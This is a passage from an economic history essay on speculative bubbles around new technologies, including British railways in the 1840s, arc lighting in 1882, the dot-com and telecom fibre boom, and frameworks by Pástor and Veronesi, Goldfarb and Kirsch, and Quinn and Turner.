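In both cases the comparison shares fell less. The results would date the economy's switch to railroads to about 1857 and its switch to the internet to 2002. The railroad date is reasonable because the first railroad bridge across the Mississippi opened in 1856, and the network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to more than 30,000 in 1860. For the internet, the three-year average of total factor productivity growth rose from about 1 per cent a year in 2002 to 2.5 per cent in 2004.

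The railroad data are thin. Before 1848, no month had usable returns for more than five railroads, and Pástor and Veronesi filled short gaps in the prices by drawing a straight line between known values. A banking panic also struck in 1857, although share prices had begun to fall before it. The ratio of railroad prices to dividends fell from 15.8 in 1852 to 6.5 in 1857, about as steeply as prices did. Dividends had therefore probably held up, as expected if a higher required return caused prices to fall. But prices may also have fallen because investors expected dividends to shrink later.

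The timing of the rise in beta is a weakness in the internet test. Each estimate used the previous 500 trading days, about two years, so the mid-2002 peak covers a period when the crash was already under way and cannot show that rising risk started it. Pástor and Veronesi also used the peak to date the switch, so the test is only partly independent.

### Profits during the dot-com crash

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model using the original code. They found that with the original settings, a crash occurs only if the economy must make an all-or-nothing decision on a fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from never switching to switching immediately, so the required return jumps. If the economy can switch at any time, good news only brings the expected date a little closer. The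 required return then rises gradually, and higher expected profits more than offset its effect on prices.

Pástor and Veronesi had also tried a version in which the economy could choose its own date and reported similar results, but they showed the price relative to book value, which does rise and fall. The price itself keeps rising because book value grows faster than the ratio declines. Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of the main settings in this version and found no crash in any of them. They could produce a crash only with extreme settings that they considered implausible.

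If the internet's success caused the crash, profits should still have been improving as prices fell. Gutierrez and Ready also tracked earnings as a share of book value for the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. Both actual earnings and analysts' forecasts fell along with prices.

This is strong evidence against the idea that success caused the dot-com crash, but weaker evidence against the argument about uncertain growth. Investors could reasonably have paid high prices in March 2000 because very high profits were possible, then sold when profits turned out to be poor.

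### Optimists and short sellers

Both of these models leave out the fact that some investors are more optimistic than others. Investors who think a price is too high can push it down only by selling, and those who own no shares have to sell short. When short selling is difficult, the price mostly reflects the views of optimists.

*DotCom Mania*, by Ofek and Richardson, found evidence of this in internet shares, which returned more than 1,000 per cent between early 1998 and February 2000 and lost all of that gain by the end of 2000. Short sellers had borrowed and sold an average of 2.8 per cent of each internet company's shares, compared with 1.8 per cent for other companies. Internet shares were also harder to borrow. Lenders paid interest on short sellers' cash deposits, and paid less when shares were scarce. By this measure, 46 per cent of internet shares were among the hardest tenth of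 all shares to borrow.

Option prices give more direct evidence that investors overpaid. An investor can combine options and a safe bond to get the same payoff as a share. If the share costs more than this combination, short sellers should be able to profit from the difference until it disappears. After allowing for trading costs, Ofek and Richardson found that the share cost more than the combination in 36 per cent of their comparisons for internet companies and 24 per cent for others. Uncertainty about the internet cannot explain such a gap because it affects both equally.

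Much of the optimism may have come from inexperienced buyers. In March 2000, institutions such as pension funds owned 26 per cent of the shares in the typical internet company, compared with 40 per cent in other companies. Internet shares typically rose 125 per cent on their first day of trading when there were few large trades, which are a sign of institutional buying, and 27 per cent when there were many. Amateurs therefore seem to have paid more, but these figures do not measure what any of the buyers believed.

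Ofek and Richardson also examined lockups, agreements that stop founders and other early shareholders from selling for some months after a company joins the stock market. The end date is known in advance, so well-informed investors should already have allowed for it. Yet internet shares fell by an average of 2 per cent relative to other internet shares over the two days around the expiry, and by 4 per cent over five days. Before the crash, newly listed shares beat an index of internet companies by 0.23 per cent a day in the six months before their lockups ended, but barely beat it in the six months afterwards.

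An unusually large number of lockups expired in 2000, and Ofek and Richardson argue that the new sellers helped to end the boom. Pastor and Veronesi replied that nobody had shown that limits on short selling had a large enough effect to explain Nasdaq prices, or had explained why those prices were so volatile. The first objection has some merit, since a fall of a few per cent when a lockup ends does not show that a whole market was several times too expensive. Both explanations could be partly right. Optimists and pessimists disagree more when there is real uncertainty, and limits on short selling then let the optimists set the price.

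### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Profits are the most useful evidence on whether a technology's success caused a crash. If prices fall while actual and expected profits keep rising, a plausible cause is that investors began to require a higher return, although buyers may also have overpaid. If profits fall too, the technology's success is an unlikely cause. Gutierrez and Ready applied this test to companies held by AI-focused funds from October 2022 to December 2025 and found that prices and profits rose together.

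Technologies that failed would provide another test. In the simulations by Pástor and Veronesi, technologies that the economy never adopted did not, on average, go through a boom and crash. If similar booms and crashes were common among real technologies that failed, economy-wide adoption could not be the usual cause. Researchers would need to choose the technologies when they first appeared, before anyone knew which would succeed.

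Neither test can establish whether buyers' hopes were reasonable. To judge that, economists would need records from the boom of what outcomes investors thought possible and how likely they thought each one was. Prices alone don't reveal this, because an investor who thinks growth might be 5 or 9 per cent can pay the same $60 as one who is sure it will be 8.3 per cent.

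## Why do some inventions draw speculation and others not?

Uncertain profits and optimistic buyers help explain booms, but many new technologies with uncertain prospects never had one. The laser and polyester both became important without a boom and bust. To find out why, Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, only some of which led to speculation.

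Goldfarb and Kirsch found no earlier study that systematically compared bubbles with cases where a bubble might have formed but didn't. They illustrate the problem with racehorses. If every Triple Crown winner ate more oats than vegetables, a breeder might conclude that oats make horses fast, but the horses that finished last may have eaten the same. Similarly, a historian who finds excited newspaper stories before every bubble needs to know how often equally excited stories appeared and no bubble followed.

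### How the study worked

Goldfarb and Kirsch took their cases from research on long waves, slow swings in economic growth that some economists attribute to major inventions. They therefore chose technologies for their importance rather than for what happened to share prices. For each one, they read histories and newspapers of the time to find out how people expected to make money from it, which companies' shares investors could buy, and who was buying them.

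No database of share prices covered the whole period, so Goldfarb and Kirsch built some price indices, including one for telephone shares from old Boston newspapers. Their measure of speculation, which they called "frothiness", gave less weight to a price swing in an untried business than to one of the same size in a well-understood business, because shares in untried businesses swing more anyway. Radio had a boom and bust, television and the telephone had milder ones, and insulin had none. Goldfarb and Kirsch then used four factors to rank the technologies by how likely each was to produce a bubble, and compared the ranking with what had happened.

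### Uncertainty about who will profit

A technology can be clearly useful before anyone knows who will make money from it. In the early 1920s, department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, RCA broadcast programmes to sell radio sets, and dozens of independent companies entered both the broadcasting and radio-set businesses. In the 1880s, nobody had a working electricity meter, so electric lighting companies did not know whether to charge by the lamp, by the amount of power or by subscription. It was also unclear whether bulb makers or power suppliers would make the profits.

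Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that such uncertainty can push up share prices across a whole industry, because each possible way of making money attracts its own believers. Suppose ten companies are competing for a market that everyone agrees will be worth $1 billion to a single winner. Each company has admirers who give it a 50 per cent chance of winning, and they set its price because doubters cannot easily sell short. Each company is then valued at $500 million and the ten together at $5 billion, five times what the winner will be worth. If a patent guaranteed that one company would win, disagreement about the winner could not inflate prices.

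Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, found a similar pattern in data on more than a million patents. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40 per cent more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices hardly moved, although their profits suffered.

The telephone shows that a steep rise in share price can also come from a fall in uncertainty. In mid-1879 National Bell could get only $50 each for shares with a face value of $100. Western Union, the leading telegraph company, was a threatening competitor, and Bell's patent was open to challenge. Soon afterwards the two companies agreed to stay out of each other's business, and within months Bell sold the last of those shares for $600 each. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that the buyers may have been speculating, or may have been paying a sensible price for a company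 that had just lost its most dangerous rival.

### Shares to buy and a story to believe

People can speculate on a technology only if they can buy something whose price depends on it, such as shares in a pure-play firm, a company that depends almost wholly on one technology. RCA was radio's main pure play, and its shares lost 97 per cent of their price between 1929 and 1932. Many other important technologies had no pure-play firm on the stock market, because private firms developed them or large firms made them alongside many other products.

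Bell was also a pure play, but few people could buy into it at first. In 1879, twelve of National Bell's 338 shareholders owned 56 per cent of the shares. The others held an average of about 11 shares, worth more than $1,100 at face value, or about three times what an average American worker earned in a year. Public trading became easier only in 1881.

Investors also need a reason to buy at the same time, and Goldfarb and Kirsch think a persuasive story provides it. A dramatic event can spread the story quickly. Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic, for example, preceded a wave of 127 share offerings by aviation-related companies. Technologies that people can see or use for themselves make better stories. Anyone with a radio could listen to the Metropolitan Opera in 1922, whereas the Nipkow disk of 1885, an essential step towards television, meant little to the public. Goldfarb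 and Kirsch found no dramatic event for the laser or polyester, and no plausible stories about how entrepreneurs would profit from them.

The story of the dot-com boom was "get big fast". An online shop was supposed to accept losses to win customers before its rivals did, and profits would follow. At $86 a share, the online toy shop eToys had a market value of $7.7 billion, 35 per cent more than the established retailer Toys "R" Us. Toys "R" Us took in as much in a single day as eToys did in all of 1999. eToys closed in March 2001.

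A moving story is not enough to draw speculation. Goldfarb and Kirsch found none in insulin, even though its dramatic effect on the health of sick children must have made as good a story as any.

### Novice investors

Novices are more likely to rely on a story because they have less experience judging prices. They are also drawn to products they know, and may assume that a useful product will be profitable. Goldfarb's example in Smith Brain Trust's *Stop Investing in What You Know* (2019) is the electronic party invitation. Investors in the 1990s could see that people would use it, but they lost money because it was hard to charge for.

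The dot-com boom attracted many newcomers, including professionals. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10 per cent of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40 per cent in 2000. For earlier periods, Goldfarb and Kirsch had to rely on indirect evidence, such as how many months an average worker had to work to buy an average share on the New York Stock Exchange.

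Their broad definition of a novice includes experienced investors who are new to a type of asset and overestimate how much it resembles the ones they know. Almost any buyer could meet this definition when a technology is new to everyone, so a researcher who knows that a bubble formed can easily find novices.

### Arc lighting in Cleveland and London

Goldfarb and Kirsch's best example is the arc lamp, which was introduced in two countries with very different stock markets. An arc lamp makes light by passing electricity between two carbon rods. The light is too harsh for a living room but good for streets and railway stations. On 29 April 1879, the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps, and newspapers reported that he had turned night into day. Later demonstrations in Britain were also successful.

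| | Cleveland | London |
|---|---|---|
| Main company | Brush Electric | Anglo-American Brush |
| Typical buyers | Wealthy local businessmen with personal connections to the company | A wide public, including small investors |
| Trading in the shares | Little, and few published prices | Heavy, on the London Stock Exchange |
| Result | No known boom and bust | Boom and bust in 1882 |

People in Cleveland and London were equally unsure how electric lighting would make money, and both had heard the same exciting story. But Cleveland had no stock exchange until 1900, and most of Brush's backers seem to have bought shares to keep them. About forty dubious promoters tried to raise money for lighting companies there, with little sign of success. Speculation was also difficult in New York, where the main exchange limited the number of companies it listed, favoured large ones and required buyers to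 pay the next day.

The London exchange would list any share that people wanted to trade, and it settled accounts once a fortnight. A speculator could therefore buy shares without having the money, sell them before the next settlement, and pay or collect only the difference. The New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting*, an 1882 letter from its London correspondent, described a "mania for electric companies" in which £4 shares had sold for £39.

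Anglo-American Brush was founded in 1880 according to *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025), though Goldfarb and Kirsch give the year as 1882. The company bought the rights to Brush's system outside North America and sold regional rights to other companies, which then raised money from the public. In 1882 investors put £2.2 million in cash into 39 British electrical ventures, and about half of it went to Anglo-American Brush and the companies that had bought rights from it. By comparison, Thomas Edison had raised only about £370,000 by 1886.

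On 16 May 1882 the stock market valued Anglo-American Brush at £1,721,000, more than seven times the £238,000 that shareholders had paid in. Three days later it was worth £600,000 less, according to an article in The Economist cited in *Shorting the Future* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2011). The article shows that at least one observer, writing very near the peak, distinguished the value of the technology from that of the shares. The writer was willing to assume that electric light had a vast future, but expected competition between the rival systems to keep shareholders from growing rich.

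The company's directors made the collapse worse. In August they paid out the cash from the regional companies as a special dividend, with a bonus for themselves. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay previously undisclosed bank loans. Brush's generator also powered too few lamps to make the light as cheap as people had hoped. By early 1884, shares on which investors had paid £8 were selling for £1.

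Parliament had been considering an electric lighting law since 1879 and passed the Electric Lighting Act on 18 August 1882, before the worst of the bubble's collapse. The Act allowed a town to buy out a private electricity supplier after 21 years for the value of its equipment, with nothing for future profits. Parliament amended it in 1888. Goldfarb and Kirsch also write that the Act delayed electric lighting in Britain, but they wrongly date it to 1885, and the timing casts doubt on their claim that Parliament passed it in reaction to the bubble.

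Many historians have blamed this clause for Britain's slow start in electricity. Kennedy and Delargy accept that the Act discouraged some investment, but they think the crash did more harm because it left engineering companies unable to raise money. For more than a decade, new investment in the industry rarely reached a fifth of its 1882 level, which is consistent with either explanation. The long delay before a town could buy supports their view, since £100 due in 21 years was worth only about £29 at a discount rate of 6 per cent.

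The comparison between the two cities supports the idea that access to shares matters, but the stock market was not the only difference. Brush Electric belonged to the inventor and his backers, whereas Anglo-American Brush made much of its money by selling rights, and its directors treated shareholders badly. A boom would also be harder to detect in Cleveland, where so few prices were published that a private investor could have overpaid without leaving any trace of one.

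### The bubble triangle

William Quinn and John Turner, two of the economists who built the index of speculation from The Times, offer a simpler framework in *Boom and Bust* (2020). Its first chapter, *The Bubble Triangle*, compares a bubble to a fire, which needs oxygen, fuel and heat. The oxygen is marketability, or how easily people can buy and sell an asset. The fuel is money and credit, and the heat is speculation, which grows as early gains attract more buyers. A new technology or a government policy provides the spark.

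Quinn and Turner call a boom and bust a "bubble" if prices at least doubled in under three years and then fell by at least half within another three, and if there was a rush of new companies or securities. They studied twelve major episodes between 1719 and 2015. Four involved new technologies: railways in the 1840s, bicycles in the 1890s, several inventions including radio in the 1920s, and the internet in the 1990s. Their list, which they say is incomplete, does not include the London electricity boom.

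The triangle mainly adds credit to Goldfarb and Kirsch's four factors. London's fortnightly settlement in effect gave every buyer a short loan, so the Brush episode fits the triangle well. But the triangle is less helpful in explaining why one technology attracts buyers and another does not. Quinn and Turner think a technology sets off a bubble when it brings unusual profits to the companies that use it, yet few dot-com companies had made any profit by the late 1990s.

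Cassis (2022), reviewing *Boom and Bust*, judges that its model explains the largest bubbles in history very well. But all twelve cases are bubbles, so the racehorse problem applies. Credit was also plentiful in many years that had no bubble. Quinn and Turner acknowledge in Financial History (2021) that all three sides of the triangle are present in the modern world, so predicting a bubble depends mostly on identifying the spark. They concede in the book's last chapter, *Predicting Bubbles* (2020), that sparks are difficult to discern. They describe the three sides as necessary for a bubble, and as sufficient once there is a "suitable" spark. If a spark counts as suitable only when a bubble follows, the claim that the three sides are then sufficient is true by definition.

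### How well the four factors predict

After settling on the four factors, Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to test them by applying them to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, personal computers, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery. According to *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), a press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, where both men taught, the factors helped to separate wild speculation from reasonable risk-taking "in every instance".

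That is publicity, and a score would need to give a detection rate and a false alarm rate. The number of correct answers can mislead, because if 24 of the 30 technologies had no bubble, someone who always answered "no bubble" would be right 24 times. Even if the framework has real skill, one that got 24 out of 30 right could still have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent. Goldfarb and Kirsch themselves discuss technologies among the original 58 for which their theory predicted a bubble that never came.

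Because they had settled the framework in advance, they could not adjust it to fit the 30 new cases. But they still had to judge how uncertain the profits from the internet had been and how persuasive its story was, when they already knew that internet shares had crashed. A stricter test would have these judgments made from the historical evidence by people who did not know what happened to share prices. That would be hard to arrange for anything as famous as the internet, but quite possible for phototypesetting.

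Part of the argument is also circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch define a bubble partly by the presence of novices and an identifiable story, so every bubble they find will have both. The framework makes a real prediction only about booms and busts.

The sample is too small to separate the effects of the four factors. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 16 ways, which leaves an average of fewer than four of the 58 technologies per combination. The factors also tend to occur together, since a pure-play firm makes a good story and a good story attracts novices. Other research has the same shortage of cases. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014) covers 16 innovations.

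Goldfarb and Kirsch say that the factors make a bubble more likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient. Elsewhere they write that a bubble cannot form without a pure-play firm and that a boom and bust cannot happen without uncertainty. The first claim is weaker and so easier to defend, but it also means that no single unexpected case can be strong evidence against the framework.

In February 2019, Goldfarb said in Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble* that a bubble was forming in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data, and that Tesla was probably overvalued. Tesla's shares rose more than tenfold over the next two years. He may still have been right about their value in 2019, but the four factors did not indicate when the price would fall or how high it would rise first.

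### What a bubble reveals about a technology

The London boom in Brush's lamps reflected how easily people could trade the shares, since the lamps were no more important there than in Cleveland. The other factors also affect speculation without measuring a technology's importance. For example, a bubble is more likely when the public can see a technology at work, and a street lamp is easier to see than a new fibre. The absence of a bubble is therefore weak evidence that a technology is unimportant, as insulin, polyester and the laser all show.

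A crash is also weak evidence of failure. strategy+business reports that 55 per cent of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for trade between businesses launched during the dot-com boom were still active at least two years after the Nasdaq's 2002 low. In a random sample of companies that looked for venture capital in 1999, 48 per cent survived for five years.

A bubble is evidence that a technology is important only if important technologies have bubbles more often than unimportant ones do, and neither framework compares the two rates. Seeing a bubble should multiply the odds that a technology is important by the ratio of the first rate to the second. If 30 per cent of important technologies and 10 per cent of unimportant ones have bubbles, a bubble triples the odds, but if both rates are 30 per cent, it doesn't change them. Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample can help to estimate the rate for important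 technologies, but it can't be used to estimate the rate for unimportant ones because it contains only major innovations. That would require listing the inventions that came to nothing and finding out how many of them had a bubble first.

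## What does a wave of investment say about the technology it pays for?

Companies can invest heavily in a technology too early, even when they have good reason to check that customers will come. An investor can sell a share the next morning, but a company can't recover the money it spends digging a tunnel, which is why a wave of investment might seem better evidence about a technology than a rise in share prices. British railway companies in the 1840s and American telecom companies in the 1990s were right that demand would grow enormously, but they expected it much too soon, and many of their shareholders lost most of their money.

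### The Railway Mania

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, most of it from a smaller boom in the 1830s. Over the next few years, promoters asked Parliament for permission to build several times as much. They needed its approval because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Almost all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. The figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Spending is also shown as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced.

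| | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Investment | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | £4.8 million | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | £5.0 million | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | £13.1 million | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | £30.0 million | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £43.9 million | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | £33.1 million | 5.7% |

Parliament authorised nearly 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848, but the network had grown by only about 5,300 miles by 1852.

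An index of railway share prices fell 64 per cent, from a peak of 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. Investment peaked in 1847, two years after prices. Even in 1850, when Parliament authorised just 8 miles of new line, companies spent £13.1 million. Few shareholders were still enthusiastic, but they had already spent so much that a small return on a finished line was better than nothing from an abandoned one. Heavy spending therefore shows what people believed when they committed their money, which may have been several years earlier.

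Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that were issued at £50, paid a 10 per cent dividend for some years and rose to £120. In late 1849 they stood at £20, and she doubted that they would pay any dividend that half-year.

Three fairly ordinary errors, in construction costs, revenue and running costs, were enough to ruin the returns on new railway lines. According to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012), promoters said that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and take in £2,000 a mile each year. Investors expected running costs to use up 40 per cent of revenue, which would leave £1,200 a mile, or 6 per cent of the construction cost. A more typical new line cost at least £30,000 a mile, took in perhaps £1,300 a year and spent half of that on running costs, which left £650 a mile, or about 2 per cent.

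Directors could hide the problem while building continued. New shares issued to pay for a branch earned no dividend until the whole branch was open. A company with 250 miles in service might divide the profits from all 250 among only the shares that had financed 150 of them, which made each dividend about two thirds higher. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, went further and committed fraud. But Odlyzko argues that fraud only delayed the discovery of losses that overbuilding had caused.

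### What railway investors could have known

Odlyzko thinks investors could have seen the danger by mid-1846 with ordinary arithmetic. Railways took in about £6 million in 1845. He infers from the size of the network investors had in mind and the profits they hoped for that they expected annual revenue of about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. There were no GDP estimates yet, but the government's tax revenue was well known, at about £58 million. Investors were in effect expecting the public to spend as much on railways as it paid in national taxes, and many people already thought those taxes barely tolerable. The science writer Dionysius Lardner set out the main problem in a widely read survey in October 1846, but investors kept paying.

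Revenue would have had to grow by almost 40 per cent a year to reach £60 million by 1852, but it grew by about 14 per cent a year, to £15 million.

But the £60 million is an inference, and investors look less foolish if they expected less. Parliament's approvals would have produced a network of nearly 12,000 miles. At the promised revenue of £2,000 a mile, it would have taken in about £24 million a year, a level British railways reached in 1859.

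There were plenty of sceptics, but most of them worried about how the railways would be financed and believed that the lines would pay once they were finished. In July 1845 The Times asked where the money for all these railways would come from. Supporters replied that Britain had found more than £100 million a year to fight Napoleon when it was poorer. Hardly anyone on either side asked the more important question of whether there would be enough passengers and freight.

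Recent history was also misleading, because anyone who looked for a precedent in 1845 would have found a railway mania that had ended well. The network had grown tenfold between 1833 and 1843, despite warnings much like those of 1845. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the boom behind that growth as wildly speculative but profitable for investors.

Buyers noticed differences between companies. Railways whose shares were expensive relative to their dividends generally went on to have faster dividend growth. In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner built a daily share index for 1843 to 1850 and used it to examine the Pástor and Veronesi model's explanation that prices fell because railways were becoming so widespread that investors required a higher return. The cuts in dividends are evidence against this being the main cause, as falling profits were in the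 dot-com crash.

The railways kept growing after investors lost money on them. In 1855 The Economist praised them as feats of engineering but added that "commercially, they are great failures". In 1905 they took in £109.4 million, or 6 per cent of GDP, far more than the £60 million that investors had apparently expected half a century earlier. The network reached about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s.

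### Fibre and the growth of internet traffic

The Nasdaq index closed at 1,005 on 9 August 1995, the day the browser company Netscape went public. It peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and had fallen to 1,185 by 23 September 2002, a loss of $4.4 trillion in market value, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch.

Telecom companies spent much of the boom laying optical fibre, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. Deseret News reported in 2001 that companies had laid 100 million miles of it around the world in two years, for $35 billion, and that only 5 per cent of it was in use. The 5 per cent figure exaggerates the waste. Digging is expensive and extra strands are cheap, so sensible companies bury spares. But falling prices also point to a glut. *Beyond the Turmoil*, an article by Gerena for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that a fast link between Los Angeles and New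 York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002.

Many of the companies' plans relied on an estimate that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. A US Department of Commerce paper reported the estimate in April 1998 and attributed it to UUNET, a large network operator. In *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko traced the claim through another company's paper to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about growth in the capacity of UUNET's own network, as Odlyzko explained three days later (2010), but the claim came to be repeated as a measure of traffic across the whole internet.

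Odlyzko worked at AT&T Labs during the boom, and in October 1998 he and his colleague Kerry Coffman published their own estimates of traffic growth. *Internet growth* reports that traffic on the main American networks did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but that from 1997 it roughly doubled each year. The evidence was partly circumstantial because most network operators kept their figures secret. One consulting firm estimated growth at about 200 per cent a year, which was still far below the popular claim.

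If traffic doubles every d years, then after t years it has multiplied by

2^(t/d)

Traffic that doubles every year grows 8-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold. A network built for the 100-day forecast would be about 250 times too large after three years, and at the true rate of doubling every year, traffic would take eleven years from the start to fill it. A company that believed only a small part of the 100-day forecast could still build far too much.

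Anyone could have checked the claim, because traffic figures for the end of 1994 were public. Doubling every three months from then until the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic by nearly 17 million. Odlyzko calculated that even if the world had 500 million users, a generous estimate, each would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

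Some investors hoped that new capacity would create its own demand. The link between the Swiss academic network and the United States is a small test of that idea. When its capacity tripled in December 1998, traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic grew about twentyfold (88 per cent a year) and capacity about a hundredfold (165 per cent a year). Some of the spare capacity was still useful, because users value the faster response of an uncongested link.

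Investment also went to the wrong part of the network. Gerena found that most of the overbuilding was on long routes between cities, while many homes and small businesses still lacked a fast connection. Extra capacity on the long routes is of little use to people without a fast connection to them.

*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* disputes how much duplicate cable American companies built. Networks often swapped or leased capacity, so several could count the same route. After excluding these shared miles, the study found no evidence of excessive entry in physical building, only in swaps and leases. Adding up companies' announcements can therefore overstate how much cable was built, although a single cable can still have far more capacity than its traffic needs.

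The telecom boom had causes besides bad traffic figures. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue that it can be understood only alongside changes in technology and regulation, which made forecasts highly uncertain. A 1996 law had opened local phone markets to new competitors, many of which expected to grow quickly.

### Why investment comes in waves

Companies may all build at once because each is afraid of being late. In Washington, D.C., telecom companies kept digging trenches beside those their competitors had dug a month earlier, until the mayor temporarily banned the work. British railway promoters did much the same in the 1830s. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) quotes the Edinburgh Review's complaint that two, three or four rival lines often started at the same time.

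Such a race can cause losses even if everyone forecasts demand correctly. Suppose two phone companies are each deciding whether to build a cable. If only one builds, it gains $40 million and the other loses $30 million as customers leave. If both build, a price war costs each $20 million. Each company is better off building whatever the other does. If its rival doesn't build, it gains $40 million instead of nothing, and if its rival does, it loses $20 million instead of $30 million. So both build and lose money. Heavy investment can therefore be a sign that competitors fear one another, even if none expects a good return.

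Suppliers' sales swing even more than their customers' business, because suppliers sell equipment for growth. If phone companies expand from 100 links to 200 one year and to 300 the next, an equipment maker sells 100 links each year. If they then stop expanding, its sales of new links fall to zero, even if every existing link is busy. American telecom companies borrowed more than $320 billion between 1999 and 2001. Suppliers' sales during the boom partly reflected lenders' willingness to lend, but an investor could easily mistake them for a sign of public demand.

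The railway press similarly depended on promoters' money. In the autumn of 1845 Britain had more than two dozen specialist railway papers, full of advertisements for new companies. Most closed soon after the advertising dried up at the end of the year. The editor of the *Railway Record*, one of the most respected, sued a promoter for £12.50 that he said the man owed for a favourable story about the promoter's railway. The paper had printed the story as if its staff had written it. Many investors depended on newspapers, including Emily Brontë, who managed her sisters' railway shares by reading every paragraph and advertisement about railways she could find.

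Cheap money also contributes to waves of investment. By 1844, good harvests and a recovering economy had left British savers with money to invest. Many had recently lost money abroad or in banks, while railways had a better record, and the new railway companies offered shares to anyone who wanted them.

### Start-ups funded in hot markets

Plentiful money also changes which projects investors choose. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared start-ups that first received venture capital in "hot" markets, when many others were getting it, with start-ups first funded in quieter times. Those from hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading, held more patents and had those patents cited more often.

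Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times investors fund everything they would have funded anyway, plus more radical ideas. The pattern was strongest among the most experienced venture capitalists. This complicates the evidence that novices flooded into venture capital during the dot-com boom, because experienced investors were also taking more risks, apparently on purpose.

In the comparison of successful companies, patents and citations are better evidence than first-day share prices, which may themselves be inflated. If more of the weak companies go bankrupt before going public, the rest will look better on average, even if investors have not chosen more innovative ones.

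In related work on what they call financing risk, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give a reason why experienced investors might behave this way. Start-ups usually raise money in stages, and an investor has to consider whether anyone will pay for the next stage. Suppose a first test costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of success. A successful company then needs another $40 million, after which it will be worth $300 million. If the second sum is sure to be available, the average profit from backing the test is

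0.1 × (300 − 40) − 10 = $16 million

If there is only a 30 per cent chance that the money will be available, this becomes

0.1 × 0.3 × (300 − 40) − 10 = −$2.2 million

so a careful investor refuses, although the technology is exactly the same. Raising the whole $50 million at the start would protect the company, but investors would give up some of their freedom to stop after a failed test. Very new technologies may therefore need a hot market to get through their early years. It also means that a rush of investment can be partly self-justifying, since each investor's money makes the others' projects less likely to run out of funds.

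### The case for productive bubbles

In *Pinpointing The AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals*, the economist and venture capitalist William Janeway (2025) worries that speculation in AI is running ahead of results. But in a passage from the article quoted by DeLong (2025), he also describes modern capitalism as a succession of productive bubbles, which raised vast sums for technologies that might transform the economy. Carlota Perez built a theory of technological revolutions around a similar idea.

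The argument is strongest when most of the benefit goes to people other than the investors, as Nordhaus's estimates suggest it usually does. Suppose a cable costs $100 million, will earn its owner $80 million and is worth $70 million to users beyond what they pay. Society as a whole would gain $50 million, but the owner would lose $20 million, so a careful investor won't build the cable and an overexcited one will.

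Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* (2025) points out that the fibre laid during the telecom boom still works. Bankruptcies after the crash also made it cheaper to use. Owners who spent $100 million on a network and want a 10 per cent annual return must earn $10 million a year after running costs. Someone who buys that network out of bankruptcy for $1 million needs only $100,000 a year for the same return. One analyst told Gerena that buyers were getting assets for one cent on the dollar. US LEC, a North Carolina phone company, used cheap leased capacity to expand across 11 states.

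Railways are a harder case. Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the mania of the 1840s benefited the British economy as a whole, but he told Harford that the benefit of another railway boom in the 1860s is debatable. He and the historians Quinn and Turner took a less favorable view of bubbles than the popular one, which is that investors lost money but Britain got its railways.

### The case against

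That story compares a bubble with building nothing, but Britain might instead have built its railways more slowly or to a plan, as much of Europe did. Quinn told Harford that funding railways through a bubble left Britain with a very inefficient network, which has caused problems ever since. In the cable example, the same enthusiasm that leads one investor to build a useful cable can easily lead two others to build cables that aren't needed. Society then spends $300 million for benefits of about $150 million.

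Some of the money builds nothing. European phone companies spent on the order of €100 billion on government licences for 3G, the mobile technology of the early 2000s. Governments received the money, so it was not lost to society, but the licences did not create any infrastructure, such as cable, that a later owner could use.

Debt can spread the damage to people who never invested. According to EconoFact, American railroad companies that had borrowed heavily could not sell enough bonds to keep going, and their failures brought down one of the largest banks in New York and led to the financial panic of 1873. Quinn thinks the crash in British railway shares in the 1840s did limited harm because banks had stayed out of the bubble. The boom still put pressure on everyone who needed to borrow. During the financial crisis of 1847, The Times called the competition for money a battle of life or death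 between railways and trade.

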